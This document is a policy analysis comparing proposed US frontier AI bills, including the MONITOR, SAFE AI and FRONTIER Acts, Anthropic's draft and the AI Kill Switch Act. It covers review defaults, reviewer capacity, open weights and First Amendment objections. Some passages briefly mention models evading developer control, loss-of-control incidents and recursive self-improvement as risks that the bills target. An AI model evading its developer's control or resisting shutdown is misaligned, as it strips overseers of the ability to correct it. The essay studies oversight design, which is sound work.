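No American authority has a legal right to the access that such tests require. Several bills would create that right, and two of the most ambitious appeared in the first week of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two with a revised version of an earlier bill. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in whether a developer has to wait for a decision.

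Congress is unlikely to pass any of them this year, and any that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so a bill in the next Congress would need support from at least four Republicans, and many more if the president vetoed it.

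### The proposals by the four settings

| Proposal | What the company files | New evidence | Default | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | An application for approval | Yes, from independent verification organisations | No release | The company |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A safety framework and incident reports | Yes, from government evaluators inside the company | Release if the model meets federal standards, unless the government blocks it | The company must meet the standards; the government must find a danger to block |
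| FRONTIER Act, July version | Corporate details, a safety framework and a report on each model | Yes for the largest developers, from independent verification organisations | Release | The government |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Much the same | Much the same | Release, unless the government blocks it | The government |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluations | Yes, from registered evaluators | Release | The government must show an imminent, severe risk |
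| AI Threat Prevention Act | Results of safety tests | Yes, from independent testers | No use or release before testing | The company must have the model tested; the most dangerous systems are banned |

Only the MONITOR Act would clearly require pre-approval. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime and think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

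The SAFE AI Act would put government staff inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the draft on 2 December. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Earlier, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) described the proposal as a floor that states could build on.

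Many advocacy groups want federal standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for binding, government-set standards with mandatory independent evaluations. But someone has to write those standards first, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's own proposal for a federal law rely on methods that do not yet exist. The SAFE AI Act would have the same problem, and most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, by which time a model on sale today could be obsolete.

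An older bill also ties deployment to testing. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a proposal by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to keep advanced systems off the market until they meet safety criteria, with the Energy Department running the tests. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the penalty for non-compliance is at least $1 million a day. The Senate referred the bill to a committee in September 2025, and Legisletter lists no action since.

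### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July, as Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as developers grow:

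- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it is deployed, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, hire an auditor every year to check compliance, and regularly send officials a summary of the risks from internal use.
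- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation.

A developer must register its name, addresses, owners and contacts before it may develop or operate a frontier model, but the registration doesn't have to include anything about what the model can do. The incident rule is broader than California's because it covers loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

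The verification organisations would go further than the auditors in Illinois by judging whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, as well as whether it keeps its promises. They would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. A model would meet their standard if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which could permit large risks. For example, a model with a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass if its developer persuaded the assessor that it would bring $100 billion in benefits, because the expected loss is only $50 billion.

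Under the bill, a developer whose safeguards fall short has 14 days to explain what it will do about them. The organisation then gives its opinion, and the explanation and opinion both go to the Commerce Department. The bill sets a penalty for failing to respond but none for leaving the problem unfixed, although later regulations could require corrective action. Only an imminent catastrophic risk must be reported to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

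The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model, including its development and internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding that the danger still exists.

Like California's law, the bill sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The gap in Fable 5's safeguards would probably not have met this threshold. The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of such a risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, though they might still try to justify such controls on other grounds.

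The July version would have overridden the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists as its targets. Trahan's November revision dropped the override. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision instead sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help. The revision still has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

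### Anthropic's draft and other narrow powers

In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on that scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, but could not make payment depend on a particular result.

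Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. The second criticism also applies to the July FRONTIER Act, which has nearly the same threshold and rules out other federal powers. The FRONTIER Act is stronger mainly in its provisions for the period before an emergency, especially the continuing assessment of a developer's safeguards.

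A high threshold for blocking a release protects developers from arbitrary decisions, which Anthropic has good reason to want after June, but it works badly when the evidence is uncertain. If officials think a model has a one in ten chance of enabling a disaster sometime in the next two years, they would find it difficult to call the danger imminent, even though the expected harm may be enormous.

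Other proposals add emergency powers without requiring a review before release. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would let the federal government block models, impose a legal duty of care on developers, and override state AI laws.

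The strictest proposals include bans. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal the advocacy group published on 4 December, would require independent tests before anyone uses or deploys a covered system and would prohibit the most dangerous systems outright. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A ban still depends on tests, because somebody has to determine whether it applies to a given system.

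### Mixed designs

A law does not have to treat every model the same way. These four designs combine features of notification and pre-approval:

- **A notice that triggers tests.** The developer notifies the authority, which can order tests of any model that looks worrying. The FRONTIER Act has a version of this, since officials could order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a substantial modification.
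- **A review deadline with a stated default.** The law gives officials, say, 30 days and specifies what happens if they miss the deadline. The default can vary with the danger. Silence might allow a developer to sell access through its own servers but not to publish the weights.
- **Staged release.** A few trusted users get the model first, then the public, and only then, if at all, does the developer publish the weights. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 was an informal example.
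- **Approval above a capability threshold.** Every model takes a screening test, and only those that score above a set level need approval.

| Design | Too few reviewers | An updated model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that triggers tests | Models that officials have no time to consider go on sale | Works if updates also require notice | Too late unless notice comes well before publication |
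| Deadline with a stated default | The default decides most cases | Each major update restarts the clock | Silence should mean no |
| Staged release | Officials can keep reviewing during the early stages | A much stronger version should go back a stage | Publication comes last, after the most evidence |
| Approval above a threshold | Fewer models need a full review | An update can cross the threshold unnoticed | The screening test must cover versions that outsiders have modified |

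Staged release is the only one of the four that produces evidence from real use before the public gets access. But trusted users are not representative of attackers. They may find that a model is very good at repairing software without any of them trying to misuse it.

### How many reviewers AI would need

The few frontier developers release many models and updates. Suppose six companies each release a new model or major update every two months, or 36 a year in total. An authority that can run two full reviews at a time, each lasting six weeks, would complete about 17 a year. The default then determines, as it did at EPA, whether the other 19 go on sale unreviewed or join a queue. By the end of the first year, that queue would take more than a year to clear.

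A capability threshold helps if the screening test is reasonably good. If officials review as many models as they can in order of arrival and let the rest through, a dangerous model has about a 53% chance of escaping review. If a screening test selects no more than 17 models a year, officials can review all of them, and a dangerous model escapes only if the test misses it. Even a test that misses 30% of dangerous models would be an improvement, but one with a low token limit might miss far more.

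Continuing oversight may require a manageable number of staff. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took roughly 28 person-weeks. Doing a similar study twice a year at six companies would take 336 person-weeks, or about seven full-time staff. Covering four such questions would take about 28 staff. Testing individual models would add to this, but the total would probably still be far fewer people than administer the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). Finding people with the right skills whom AI companies have not already hired would be harder.

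The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would use private organisations to increase capacity, while the SAFE AI Act relies on government staff. Private organisations can pay higher salaries than the government and charge developers for the work. Under the July FRONTIER Act, though, developers' duty to hire one would begin up to a year after the Commerce Department first licensed an organisation with room for a client, and would never begin if no organisation qualified. The department has 180 days to write the licensing rules, so the first assessments might not start until 18 months after the law passed.

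The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* points out that safety claims about AI still depend on the companies' own tests or on assessors that the companies select. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose among licensed organisations, so an organisation known for leniency might attract more business. To counter this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and would revoke an organisation's licence if it approved safeguards that turned out to be inadequate. But the bill would also protect licensed organisations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove another reason to be strict.

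Industry groups have a different objection. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a warning from NetChoice, a trade group, that audits in an earlier draft could put trade secrets at risk. The July text partly addresses this by letting developers impose confidentiality rules. For the annual compliance audit, developers can also require auditors to work on the company's premises and restrict their note-taking.

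### How approval weakened for medical devices

An overworked authority will look for quicker ways to approve familiar products. The FDA's premarket notification route for medical devices, known as 510(k), shows how this can go wrong. A device is cleared by comparison with an older one, called the predicate, which may itself have reached the market because it resembled a still older one. The last thorough evidence of safety may therefore come from a device many steps earlier in the chain, or may never have existed.

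The best-known case is the ASR XL, a metal hip implant made by DePuy. The FDA cleared it without a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its chain of predicates in the *New England Journal of Medicine* through 95 devices and more than five decades.

Most AI medical devices have also come to market by this route. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, found that more than a third of those the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021 had an immediate predicate without any AI. In radiology, the software's task often changed from one device to the next in the chain of predicates.

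Supporters of the 510(k) route can fairly say that it gets useful devices to patients sooner and that most of them cause no such harm. Repeating every clinical trial for a small change would be wasteful. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, still recommended replacing the route because being similar to an older device does not establish that a new one is safe.

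An AI law could drift in the same direction if officials approved each version because it was only slightly more capable than the last. Ten gains of 10% would make a model about 2.6 times as capable by whatever measure they used. Officials could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one they fully tested and requiring a new full test after a fixed period.

Medical-device law also offers a better way to handle updates. Since 2022 the FDA has had explicit power to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the company can then make those changes without applying again. An AI authority could similarly let a developer fix bugs or strengthen safeguards freely, but require new tests if the model gained tools, received much more training or exceeded a set score on a cyber test.

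The July FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification is more open to dispute. The Act defines it as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new risk assessment necessary, and leaves the detailed criteria to regulation. A developer that retrains a model but sells it in exactly the same way might claim that the definition does not apply. As a safeguard, verification organisations must report within seven days of determining that new capabilities have invalidated an earlier favourable finding.

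### Releasing the weights

Emergency powers are least useful once a developer has published a model's weights. Orders under the FRONTIER Act cover modified versions of the model, but they bind only the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. Others who have already downloaded the model can keep using it. A kill switch cannot work on a copy that the developer does not control, so the AI Kill Switch Act would have to either exempt published weights or effectively prohibit them.

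The July FRONTIER Act treats publishing the weights as an example of a substantial modification, so the developer must publish a new report. But the report may appear at the same time as the weights. Unless officials already knew of the plan, they would have no time to act on anything alarming in the report. Even a notification law could avoid this by requiring developers to give notice 30 or 60 days before publishing the weights.

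Pre-approval gives stronger protection than notification, but only against developers the law can reach. If a foreign company publishes a comparable model, Americans can download that one instead. This weakens the case for blocking an American release when a similar foreign model is already available, but it is a poor reason to allow the first release of a new dangerous capability, which no other developer has made available yet.

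Open models also have benefits. Outside researchers can examine them closely, and users can run them without sending private data to a developer. A law could preserve most of these benefits by requiring approval only for the few open models near the frontier. Testers would then have to try modifying each model as an outsider would, for instance by retraining it to remove its safeguards.

### Regulating the developer instead of each release

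Some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release, which is a strong reason to regulate how a company works as well as what it sells. A developer's security, monitoring and incident response protect against dangers from all its models. An inspector who knows the company can also follow a model through many updates without starting again each time. Senator Schiff made a related argument in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), which called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

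Supervising the developer also makes it easier to spare small companies. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties depend on revenue and spending, so a university laboratory or a start-up would not face them just for training one large model.

The drawback of regulating the developer is that a well-run company can still release a dangerous model. Officials who judge a developer's safeguards adequate overall may miss one unexpected ability, much as bank supervisors before 2008 underestimated how far house prices would fall. Regulating the developer works better if it must also show officials test results before especially risky steps, such as publishing a model's weights.

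Thresholds based on a company's finances can also miss developers of highly capable models. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer has to publish a framework and report on internal use only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending limits. A laboratory that spent $10 billion on research but had almost no revenue would be exempt from both duties, even if it had built the most capable model in the world and used it only internally. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. If more efficient training methods produced dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

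### Constitutional objections to licensing

Under the First Amendment, courts strongly disfavour rules that require official permission to publish, which lawyers call prior restraints. Opponents of AI licensing can argue that software is expression and that publishing a model resembles publishing a book. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled that the government could not require a licence before a mathematician published encryption source code online. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling is not binding, and the government relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

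Supporters of licensing can reply that a model acts as well as communicates. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but upheld restrictions on a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. By that reasoning, Congress could restrict a model because it can break into computer networks. The reply is weaker when the danger is what a model can explain, such as how to make a pathogen, because the law would then target information more directly. The constitutional objection is also strongest for published weights, where a mistake by officials would be most serious.

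If a court treated AI licensing as a prior restraint on speech, it would matter who bears the burden of proof and what happens if the regulator doesn't respond. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to bear the burden of proof and, within a short fixed period, either grant a licence or go to court. A law that blocks release if the regulator doesn't respond, and requires the developer to prove safety, would be hard to reconcile with that ruling. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come closer to the *Freedman* safeguards because they expire and the Secretary must justify them, although the bill bars most court challenges until there is a final order. Defenders of full approval would have to persuade judges that a frontier model is more like a drug or an aircraft than a film.

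Notification and registration carry some constitutional risk too, because a duty to publish a safety report compels a company to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderate content such as hate speech. The Supreme Court has been more tolerant of rules requiring businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, as in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A score on a named cyber test is such a fact, while a company's opinion on whether its model is acceptably safe is more open to dispute. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring developers to send their assessments to officials in confidence and publish only the results of specified tests.

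Another objection is that Congress is not allowed to give government power to private organisations, such as those that would evaluate models under the MONITOR Act. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a similar objection to a private company that helps run a telephone subsidy, because the company was subordinate to the federal agency, which made the final decisions. An AI licensing law would probably survive this objection if private evaluators supplied the evidence and a government official decided whether to approve the model. That official would need enough staff and expertise to disagree with the evaluators.
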